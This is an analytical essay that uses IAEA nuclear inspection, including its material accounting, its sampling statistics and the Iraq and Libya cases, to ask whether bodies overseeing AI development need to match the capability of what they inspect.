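# Nuclear inspection as a precedent for AI guardians less capable than what they guard against

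## What nuclear inspectors measure and what they need to know

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. The agency, an intergovernmental body in Vienna, has existed since 1957 and applies safeguards in 192 states (Madden, *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, 2026). Its inspectors read ledgers, check seals, measure the contents of containers and wipe surfaces for dust. Most of them would not know how to build a nuclear weapon.

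That last point interests people who work on AI governance. A guardian, meaning a body or an AI system whose job is to detect or stop dangerous AI development by others, may have to watch developers or systems more capable than itself. It would then be working below the capability frontier, the level of the most capable actors or systems in a field at a given time. If a guardian needs technical parity, meaning knowledge and tools that match those of the party it inspects, it is unlikely to catch dangerous work at the frontier, because whoever is there is ahead of everyone else, including guardians. Nuclear inspection appears to show that a guardian can do its job without parity.

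Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of nuclear verification for lessons about AI. The strongest system in each of three families of treaty (non-proliferation, American–Soviet arms limits, test bans) had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail. The early IAEA system repeatedly missed secret plants, though in every such case the weapons programme was exposed or abandoned before the state had built a bomb. The strongest systems have a good record, but the evidence is limited. Baker finds at most a few known attempts at serious violation under them, and that count excludes any violations that went undetected.

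As early as 1946, a board of American consultants warned that inspection of an otherwise uncontrolled national atomic industry "will not be an adequate safeguard" (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). A newer doubt is whether inspection would carry over to AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an arms inspector can ask whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector would have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. An instrument can detect a substance. Whether the nuclear precedent applies to AI therefore depends on how much of the inspectors' success came from their instruments and how much from understanding what they were looking at.

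### Why the material is the place to look

A bomb needs a design, explosives, electronics and some kilograms of the right kind of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA concentrates on the uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, acquiring them is the hardest step, and designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with its own atomic mass) that a bomb-maker wants. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines highly enriched uranium as containing 20 per cent or more, and reaching that level takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then separate it from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Both routes require large, specialised installations and produce a rare substance that gives off radiation.

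This approach suits an inspector who is not at the frontier of weapons design. Plutonium emits the same radiation in an advanced weapons laboratory as in a beginner's, so a better bomb design does not help its owner hide the material. Proposals to track AI chips rest on the hope that hardware can play the same role. The approach is weaker at detecting weaponisation, the work of turning nuclear material into a working explosive, because a good deal of that work needs no nuclear material. Engineers can do that part in an ordinary building, and even exact material accounts will not reveal it.

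### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards begin with the state's own reports. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for states that have renounced nuclear weapons, the government sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It reports every later change within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurs. The state also gives the IAEA design information for each plant, covering the layout and the form, quantity and flow of the material inside. Inspectors visit to check whether the plant matches this information, and they may do so until the IAEA has verified that the plant is decommissioned.

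The agency then divides the plant into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure every transfer in and out and, when necessary, everything on hand. For each zone the bookkeeping comes down to one line:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the material that has come in, Y is the material that has gone out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. MUF, the material unaccounted for, is the difference between the plant's recorded inventory and its measured inventory. If a store starts the year with 500 kg, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, its recorded inventory is 520 kg. If inspectors then measure 518 kg at the stocktaking, the material unaccounted for is 2 kg.

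Where a site holds only countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the gap between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero, and any other result means an accounting mistake or missing items. A plant that processes powders, liquids or gases always shows a gap, because no measurement is perfect. A thief can keep accurate books and hope that the missing kilograms pass as measurement error, or he can falsify the books so that no gap appears. To catch falsified books, the inspector has to measure the containers independently and compare the results with the operator's figures.

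Seals and cameras let inspectors avoid measuring everything again at each visit. If the seal on a measured container is intact and the camera footage shows that nobody moved it, the old measurement still stands. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Inspectors can check whether a seal is intact without judging what the container is for.

During routine inspections, inspectors examine records, take their own measurements, test the operator's instruments, and service the seals and cameras. The agency normally gives the state a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, but it may make some visits unannounced. It sometimes inspects several plants at once, because an operator who is short of material could otherwise borrow some from a neighbouring plant for the day of the count. Inspectors may also take environmental samples by wiping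 surfaces for microscopic particles, whose composition shows what people did there.

The last step takes place largely at headquarters. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what the agency's own activities find, and everything else, including news, scientific papers, trade data and information that states volunteer about other states. A database collects the open sources, refreshes twice a day and ranks each item by its likely relevance. An analyst then confirms or discards each item. Krawec credits the system's success to this cross-checking, which is plausible because a state that lies in its declarations must keep the lie consistent with its shipping records and with the dust on the floors of its facilities.

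### How much, how soon, and how many checks

Inspectors have to decide how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material would need further enrichment before it could be used in an explosive. These figures allow for material lost in processing and, according to the IAEA's glossary, should not be confused with critical masses.

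Detection must also come early enough to be useful. Conversion time is an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb: seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes older IAEA guidance that the time to detection should roughly equal the conversion time. In practice, the IAEA allows more time. The IAEA (2025) describes a July 2025 letter reminding Iran that the agency's goal for detecting the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month, which is three or four times the conversion time for uranium already in metal form.

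Given a significant quantity, the number of containers to check is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a store holds N containers with equal contents, and a diverter must falsify at least d of them to collect one significant quantity. The inspector picks n at random. Each falsified container escapes selection with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Let β be the chance of missing the diversion that the agency is prepared to accept. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the sampling formula:

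n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If a facility holds 400 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty four, so d = 4. If the agency accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing the diversion, β = 0.1, and the fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562. The inspector must therefore check 1 − 0.562, or 43.8 per cent, of the containers, which the IAEA rounds up to 176. A 50 per cent chance of detection requires 64 checks, and a 20 per cent chance requires 22. The agency uses all three levels, depending on the case.

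The formula holds only if an inspector who opens a falsified container notices that material is missing. A careful diverter can make this harder by taking 200 g from each of 40 containers instead of emptying four. With d = 40, a sample of 23 will include at least one falsified container nine times in ten, but the instrument must now detect that a tenth of the contents is missing. The IAEA therefore splits its sample, using quick tests on many items to find empty ones and slower, more precise measurements on a few to find small shortfalls.

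The 8 kg figure is the only part of this calculation that requires weapons knowledge. Given that figure, the inspector needs a random selection and a good instrument. But if a skilled builder could make a weapon with less, every sample size calculated from the figure would be too small, and no measurement inside the plant would reveal the mistake.

### The limit of measurement

More checking gives more certainty in a store of sealed containers, but it may not in a plant that processes material in bulk. For a plant that reprocesses spent fuel to recover plutonium, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent (one standard deviation) in closing a material balance. It derived this figure in the 1970s from operating experience and regards it as achievable in normal operation.

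In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency commonly treats a gap as statistically significant when it exceeds two or three standard deviations, which here means 160 or 240 kg. The annual balance is therefore nearly useless for detecting the theft of 8 kg over a year. With the threshold at two standard deviations, the probability of finding a significant loss would be about 2.9 per cent after such a theft, compared with about 2.3 per cent if nobody had taken anything.

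Calculating the material balance more often helps somewhat. A monthly balance in the same plant would cover about 670 kg, and 1 per cent of that is under 7 kg, so the abrupt loss of a few significant quantities would stand out. Gradual losses would still go undetected. Repeated measurements also do not correct a systematic error, such as a faulty calibration, which pushes every reading the same way. The agency therefore supplements the balance with cameras, seals, checks on the plant's design, and monitoring of trends over several years.

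An inspectorate can fall short because its instruments are too coarse for the flow of material it has to watch, however much its staff know about weapons. A bomb designer with the same scales and samples would face the same 80 kg.

### What the agreements let inspectors see

Even a perfect instrument is useful only where inspectors are allowed to take it, and how much access they get depends on the type of agreement the state has with the IAEA. In the IAEA's summary of its findings for 2024, the conclusions closely follow the level of access.

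| Agreement | What inspectors may see | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol | Declared material, plus wider information and access to more places | 75 states: all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. 61 states: declared material did |
| Comprehensive, without an Additional Protocol | Declared material, in routine inspections at agreed points only | 31 states: declared material remained in peaceful use |
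| Comprehensive, with the original small quantities protocol | Very little | 15 states: no conclusion |
| Item-specific (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The material, facilities and other items under the agreement | Those items remained in peaceful use |
| Voluntary offer (the five recognised nuclear-weapon states) | Selected facilities | Material there remained in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

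The small quantities protocol dates from 1974 and was a convenience for states with little or no nuclear material. According to a 2025 IAEA report, the protocol's original form suspends both the state's duty to send an initial report and the agency's right to verify anything there. Inspectors in those states may be as competent as anywhere else, but they have nothing to examine.

A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Routine access covers only the records and "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on. The agency can request a special inspection to go further if it considers the state's information inadequate for it to do its job. It must consult the state first, so an inspector who suspects a hidden plant has to raise the suspicion with the government that may be hiding it, and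 the agency needs that government's agreement to gain access to further places.

The Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model text, was a response to inspectors' failure to see what Iraq was doing beside its declared sites. A state that accepts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and lets inspectors into places where it has declared no material. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, but this can be two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. They may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine shipping records. They must choose their visits selectively, because the text forbids the agency to verify the new information "mechanistically or systematically". Baker notes that inspecting a suspect site is politically much easier under these protocols, and happens much more often where one is in force.

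The IAEA can draw its broader conclusion, that all the nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, only when both agreements are in force. This conclusion means that the agency evaluated all the information available to it and found no indication of diversion or undeclared work. It is a finding about evidence, so reaching it can take years. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others. It could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities.

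Seals, cameras and random samples make it possible for a small staff to do this work. According to an IAEA bulletin, the safeguards department has around 870 people from nearly 100 countries, including about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field. In one annual count the IAEA had 230,754 significant quantities under safeguards, or about 840 for each of those inspectors. In 2023 it spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, between four and five days each. The most recent figures, in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), are for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 seals, nearly 1,000 samples and over 2,800 commercial satellite images. Madden reports that the head of the department, Massimo Aparo, describes the conditions as more financially strained than ever before.

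### Building, recognising, measuring

Nuclear inspection draws on three kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others. Building knowledge is knowing how to make the weapon. Recognition knowledge is knowing the weapon's signatures, the physical traces of an activity that an outsider can measure, and which of them point to a weapon and which to a power station. Measurement knowledge is knowing how to get a reading that will stand up when the other side disputes it. It is therefore too crude to say that inspectors know less than the people they inspect.

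The IAEA's measurement capability is as good as anyone's. Its laboratories can determine the isotopic make-up of single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Its sampling teams work in pairs to avoid contaminating the evidence, and before entering a site they may swipe their own hands and clothing so that the laboratory can tell whether they brought a particle in. The IAEA needs this capability because an operator with much better instruments than the inspectors' could divert nuclear material in amounts too small for them to detect. Inspectors therefore need technical parity with a plant's measurement laboratory, but not with a weapons laboratory.

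Recognition takes more judgement. The agency's analysts work out acquisition paths, the plausible sequences of steps by which a given state could obtain one significant quantity. In the glossary's example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. An analyst must understand the nuclear fuel cycle thoroughly to draw up such a path and to know what equipment and residues each step would involve. But the fuel cycle is largely a civil industry, so people can learn it without working on weapons. The inspectorate can also hire these people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and note that arms control recruits from fields with limited private-sector alternatives. They compare this with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the AI frontier, for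 whom an AI inspectorate would have to compete.

The agency mostly avoids needing to know how to build a bomb by assuming the worst. It sets its conversion times as if the state already had every facility it requires, had tested its processes, and had made, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The standard inspection criteria likewise rest on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a usable form. The agency therefore doesn't have to judge how good a country's bomb designers are. A few planning figures, such as the 8 kg, do depend on knowledge of bomb-building, but an inspector can apply them without being able to derive them.

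This partly explains why the IAEA does not normally employ weapon designers. Another reason is legal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state in any way to make nuclear weapons, and the other parties promise not to seek or receive such help. A department with staff from nearly 100 countries, most of which have made that second promise, is a poor place to keep bomb designs. Inspected states also have secrets to protect, and under the Additional Protocol they can insist on managed access, arrangements that keep proliferation-sensitive information from inspectors. The agency can assign an inspector to a country only if that country agrees, and a government might well object to an inspector from a foreign weapons laboratory.

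The arrangement works for disputes about material, but it doesn't help inspectors decide whether a set of drawings or a record of tests with explosives relates to a bomb. Planning figures can't answer that question, so the agency has had to borrow people who could.

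## Iraq and Libya: finding hidden programmes with borrowed specialists

The IAEA first borrowed specialists on a large scale in Iraq in 1991, after the Gulf War. Iraq had spent most of the previous decade trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly on a site that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991. Both men had inspected the programme, Jay Davis as an accelerator specialist from an American weapons laboratory and David Kay as an IAEA official who led three of the teams. Other counts of the staff are lower. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) gives 10,000 or more. *Nuclear*, a chapter of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led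 team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, gives several thousand. Even the lowest count is several times the present size of the IAEA's safeguards department.

### A secret programme beside inspected reactors

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Under its safeguards agreement, inspectors checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. These areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to Leslie Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Thorne, a senior safeguards official who later led one of the inspections in Iraq, adds that the press had speculated for years about secret work there, but nobody had given the IAEA hard information.

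In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, another reactor at Tuwaitha. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that this attack had made them start a secret enrichment programme. Their original intentions for Osirak remain unknown. From 1982 Iraqi scientists at Tuwaitha worked on electromagnetic isotope separation. A calutron, the machine for this, sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the isotopes land in different places and the operator can collect them separately.

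Iraqi engineers built several generations of calutrons at Tuwaitha while the reactors were running and inspectors were visiting. Davis and Kay defend the IAEA by noting that routine inspections followed declared nuclear material, so they did not reach the buildings that housed the calutrons. The agency could have requested a special inspection but had not, and there is no record that any government asked for one in Iraq or offered data to support one.

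The IAEA's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, so they went without information those agencies had. For example, the United States knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was also a major producer of uranium concentrate, and bombed it on the third night of the war, but the IAEA did not know what the plant produced (Kelley 2023, *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*). Much of what follows depends on the account of Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who twice served as a director of the IAEA's inspections in Iraq.

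Iraq also cheated on a small scale inside the inspected area. It secretly made about 3 g of plutonium in its Soviet-built reactor and another 3 g from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The total is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so inspectors were unlikely to notice it. The calutrons were a far larger omission, but even a bomb designer visiting the same reactor halls twice a year would have missed them, because they were not in those halls.

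### The discovery in 1991

The UN Security Council set the cease-fire terms on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to declare its weapons programmes and give inspectors access to any site or person they chose. A new body, the UN Special Commission, took charge of chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear programme and set up an Action Team outside its normal structure. The team began with four professionals and two clerks. Iraq declared on 18 April that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. On 27 April it made a partial declaration, which according to the Federation of American Scientists listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out its enrichment plants and weapons sites.

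The first inspection began on 14 May. At Tuwaitha the team split into two groups. One did the ordinary safeguards work of looking for the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA had monitored before the war. It soon found most of the fuel, including some that Iraqi staff had buried in pits on farmland during the bombing. The other group looked for a secret programme. It found buildings that had been stripped of equipment, wrecked further after the air raids and covered with debris from elsewhere.

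The inspectors also visited Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad. American planners had thought the site might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They had not treated it as especially important until a pilot who had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. Heavy raids followed. Iraq told the inspectors that the site made transformers, but they noticed that it needed far too much electricity for that and had many identical distribution cabinets. The main building measured about 80 by 120 metres and stood between two others full of transformers. One of those two buildings had 64 doors with a one-megawatt transformer behind each, and the site had its own 175-megawatt substation. The team could rule out centrifuges and missiles, but it left without knowing what the site was for.

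Over the next few weeks, other people explained what the inspectors had seen. While the first team was still in Iraq, a man fled the country and said he had been an electrical engineer in a huge electromagnetic separation project. As soon as the team had gone, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, decisive evidence that the inspectors had recorded but could not yet interpret. The veterans had worked on calutrons in the 1940s and could tell what such a building was for.

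On the second inspection, Kay's team chased the discs, which were magnets for the separators. On 23 June the team reached a military compound at Abu Gharaib, where guards refused to let them in. The inspectors photographed boxed equipment through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up. When Iraq admitted them three days later, the compound was empty. Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every attempt so far. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*, an American satellite was following the discs from camp to camp, and Washington sent their new location to Kay in a coded message through Bahrain.

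On 28 June the team arrived without notice at a military transport compound at Fallujah. Davis and Kay believe this was the first no-notice inspection anywhere. The guards again kept the gate shut, but they let some inspectors climb a water tower just inside the fence, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove 30 km round the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired at the inspectors and searched them but did not get the film. Iraq later assembled a substitute convoy at Fallujah, and the team spent two days documenting that the photographed equipment was not on it.

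On 7 July Iraq declared that it had used three enrichment methods, electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, but still denied any work on a bomb. In September Kay returned with 45 people, and in two dawn raids on offices in Baghdad they found the programme's records, including a progress report on weapon design. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days before letting it leave with the papers. About 70,000 pages went to Vienna. In October Iraq admitted that it had researched weaponisation and built a complex at Al Atheer for this purpose.

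### How far the programme had got

Davis and Kay report that, at the time of the bombing, Tarmiya had eight separators in operation and 17 in assembly, in a hall designed for 70. At full design performance, the plant could have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Actual performance was much lower. One separator they cite was available 15 to 25 per cent of the time, against a planned 55 per cent. Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced some 600 g of uranium at an average enrichment of 4 per cent, and less than a gram above 10 per cent.

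That output contains about 24 g of uranium-235, roughly one three-thousandth of a significant quantity. The Iraq Survey Group puts the plant's production even lower, at "micrograms of enriched uranium". On either figure, there was almost no product for inspectors to find, even though Iraq had built most of the plant. Davis and Kay still estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, but admitted they did not know whether its engineers could have made all 70 separators work as designed.

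Tarmiya could therefore be spotted by an industrial input, electric power, years before it could have produced enough material for a bomb. This is encouraging for proposals to monitor the inputs of AI development. But the purpose of the transformers was unclear until someone who knew what a calutron plant looked like examined the pictures.

### Why the experts discounted calutrons

The United States had used calutrons for its first atomic bomb and abandoned them once a cheaper process, gaseous diffusion, was working. By the 1980s the standard choice for a new programme was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning tube that separates the isotopes by weight. The New York Times reported in 1991 that American analysts had dismissed the possibility of Iraqi calutrons because they considered the machines slow and inefficient. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error, made by the IAEA and independent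 experts as well as by governments. Some specialists still found it hard to believe that Iraq had built calutrons after the inspectors had begun to uncover the plant.

The analysts were right about the machine, but they wrongly assumed that Iraq would want what an advanced state wanted. Iraq could accept an inefficient method for the sake of secrecy because it had a great deal of cheap hydroelectric power, much of it idle. It could start from unclassified American data, and the parts it needed were free of export controls. It ordered large iron cores for the magnets from Europe as rough castings, to specifications that would not arouse suspicion, and did the final machining at home. It had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because it feared that shopping for the equipment would attract attention.

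The process had also improved since the 1940s. Thorne objects to calling it "obsolete", because computers and large particle-accelerator technology could transform it for anyone not much concerned about the expense. Davis and Kay report that Iraqi engineers used microprocessors and fibre optics to make the machines more reliable, and that the failure to allow for such gains contributed to the misjudgement.

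At least one outsider, Gsponer (2001), writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he had concluded in 1979 that Iraq meant to use this process. But he published this recollection long afterwards, and 1979 is three years before Iraqi officials say the work began, so his account proves little about what others could have known.

The episode still counts against the idea that a guardian must be at the capability frontier. People who knew a 45-year-old machine recognised the right answer, which people at the frontier of enrichment dismissed. A guardian needs broad knowledge here, including of methods that the leaders gave up because of cost. An AI guardian that watches only for the training methods that leading laboratories use could make the same mistake about a developer who accepts a slower method to stay hidden.

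### Who supplied what

Kelley's account makes it possible to separate the IAEA's contribution from everyone else's.

| Who | What they brought to the inspections |
|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards staff | Finding and measuring the declared material, then the tonnes of undeclared material |
| American nuclear laboratories | Knowledge of weapons and of electromagnetic separation, with training in intelligence analysis |
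| Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States | Centrifuge specialists, who had followed Iraq's purchases for years |
| Intelligence services, mainly American | Satellite images, site drawings, photographs from a U-2 aircraft, and briefings in Bahrain on what to look for |
| Arabic linguists | Deciding on the spot which documents to seize |
| An American dam engineer and French military divers | Testing rumours of nuclear sites hidden near a dam and beneath a housing complex by the Tigris |

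The field work came to about 3,000 person-days between 1991 and 1995, not counting the UN staff who ran the vehicles, radios, housing and medical care. That is roughly a fifth of the days the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2023 alone. Finding people with the right knowledge and telling them where to go was a bigger problem than the number of inspectors.

The centrifuge specialists brought the most specific knowledge. They arrived with the serial numbers of manufacturing machines they knew suppliers had delivered to Iraq. Yet the Iraq Survey Group notes that during the war the coalition did not find or target either Iraq's main centrifuge research site or the plant under construction at Al Furat. Kelley says Western intelligence first learned of Al Furat when Iraq accidentally declared it.

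Even the best specialists got stuck without access to people who knew the design. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former inspector recalls that some of the world's leading centrifuge experts could not make sense of parts of an Iraqi design. Iraq took two years to produce the man who understood it, and he explained it in five minutes. The inspector thinks that about four years of work on the centrifuges could have been done in about four months with the right people in the room. Much of the delay ended only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons effort, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and 17 tonnes of high-strength steel, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs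 to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

According to Kelley, the Action Team alone might have accounted for the old, declared material, but it probably would not have found the tonnes of uranium that Iraq had accumulated in secret, and almost certainly not the enrichment plants. He writes that knowledge of the weapon programme was "completely absent" at IAEA headquarters. Kelley was one of the borrowed specialists, so he has some reason to rate their contribution highly. But Thorne, who came from the safeguards department, agrees on the essential points: national sources provided the leads, and calutron veterans interpreted the photographs.

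Kay went further in 1992, telling the Los Angeles Times that to take apart a weapons research facility, "you have to have worked in one or known how to ..." If he was right, inspectors need building knowledge at one stage of the job. The 1991 inspections support his claim in one respect, since specialists had to judge from the weapon programme's papers and equipment what Iraq had been working on. The detection work supports it less, because counting transformers, following trucks and photographing magnets did not require knowing how to build a bomb.

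### What borrowing cost

Member states that lend experts also have their own interests. While Iraq was holding Kay's team in the car park, the inspectors reported their findings by satellite telephone to the American State Department, and the UN later apologised. Iraq's deputy prime minister called Kay a CIA agent. The UN Special Commission later allowed some missile inspectors to plant sensing devices that had nothing to do with their mandate. Kelley says this ruined the commission's reputation, and the UN reorganised it under a new name in 1999. The United States had at first offered its own nuclear emergency organisation, with several hundred people on call, for all the nuclear work. The UN inspections did not use it, partly because a team drawn entirely from the country that had led the war would not have been credible.

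Borrowed intelligence could also be wrong. Informants reported weapons factories under Saddam Hussein's palaces and highly enriched uranium in Iraqi graveyards. The inspectors could reject the graveyard story because they had their own knowledge of the programme. Iraq had never mastered production of highly enriched uranium, and the inspectors had accounted for all that it had imported. An inspectorate that depends entirely on tips cannot check them this way.

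The inspectors made false accusations of their own. Several environmental samples became contaminated while the IAEA was handling them and appeared to show nuclear work that had never taken place. These results were used in charges against Iraq. Kelley admits that he and the other first samplers had no training and collected a lot of soil around explosive test sites, which was useless because ordinary soil contains uranium. The agency's strict precautions against contamination date from this experience. Until the inspectors improved how they handled samples, their sensitive instruments had made their conclusions less reliable.

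### 2002–2003: when the inspectors were right

Inspections stopped in 1998 and resumed in late 2002, with an American-led invasion in prospect. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could assemble a weapon by the end of the decade, according to the *Case Study* of Iraq by the presidential commission that reviewed the intelligence failure. On 7 March 2003, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". Its statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, explains how the agency had examined the main claims.

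The American judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes, according to the commission's findings as reproduced by OnTheIssues (2005). In early 2001 the agencies had learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 of them from Hong Kong, made of an alloy strong enough for centrifuge rotors. A later New York Times investigation found that until then the agencies had agreed that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear programme. The CIA consulted people from the Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges. They concluded that the tubes were better suited to nuclear use than to any other, according to a book passage quoted in National Review.

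Other American analysts disagreed, especially at the Department of Energy. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes two of the disputes. CIA analysts argued that the tubes were too good for rockets. Engineers elsewhere replied that unskilled rocket-makers copying a foreign design would ask for high quality, because they would not trust themselves to depart from the original. The CIA also believed Iraq was paying a premium price, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy a higher price than Iraq had negotiated. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reports that the administration had to acknowledge these dissenters after the institute revealed their views, and then tried to discredit them.

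The IAEA set out to learn why Iraq wanted these particular tubes, which were 81 mm across. Iraq said it was copying a rocket. Inspectors collected design documents, purchasing records, committee minutes and samples, and interviewed the people involved. They found that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. The copies did not work well, and over the years several committees took up the project and each changed the specifications. This explained the odd precision that had looked suspicious to officials in Washington. The agency also brought in international experts in centrifuge manufacturing, who thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to make centrifuges from the tubes.

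According to Kelley, the trading company that had sought the tubes opened all its files to two inspectors, asking only that they limit their copying because sanctions had made paper and toner scarce. The tubes were cheap, and their specification matched the casing of an Italian rocket in NATO service. A team that included French computer forensic specialists later copied the hard drives of other trading companies and traced further transactions that the press had reported as nuclear, including ring magnets supposedly for centrifuges that were actually for loudspeakers.

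The claim about uranium from Niger was easier to disprove, and doing so required no nuclear knowledge. Several states had given the IAEA documents describing an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. American intelligence had reviewed the same documents extensively. The agency's staff obtained genuine correspondence from the government of Niger and compared its form, contents and signatures with those of the documents. They concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the documents were "not authentic". Democracy Now!'s *US, UK Relied on Forged Document*, relaying the *Washington Post*, reports that some of the names and titles did not match the people who held office at the time.

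The invasion began that month, and the Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with the resources of the occupying powers. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. It found no attempt to restart the programme and no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. According to the Arms Control Association, the presidential commission said the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. But the IAEA had not found everything. The Survey Group uncovered documents and equipment that two scientists from the old enrichment programme had kept. In 2014 some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds were found in Mosul, and Kelley says the IAEA's safeguards department had apparently not known of them.

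The IAEA did better with fewer resources because its staff could walk into the factory and read the purchase orders, and because they had been studying Iraq's programme since 1991. Its Action Team suspected that the CIA had assigned nobody to Iraq after 1998 and that new analysts were recycling old reports. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the war, records that the IAEA repeatedly asked states for usable information and received only a limited amount. The people from Oak Ridge knew more about building centrifuges than most inspectors did, which helped them judge whether the tubes could serve in a centrifuge but couldn't show them why Iraq had ordered the tubes.

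The comparison is limited because Iraq was hiding a programme in 1991 but had none in 2003, when its officials were eager to prove this to avoid a war. Inspectors who can confirm that a cooperative state has no programme may still need help to find one that a state is hiding.

### Libya: bomb drawings and an unnoticed factory

In October 2003 Britain and others intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. That December Libya announced it would give up its secret nuclear programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces the programme to the early 1980s. From the 1990s Libya bought centrifuge technology from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who sold enrichment equipment and designs abroad. It eventually ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they included no rotating components.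 Libya said it had enriched no uranium.

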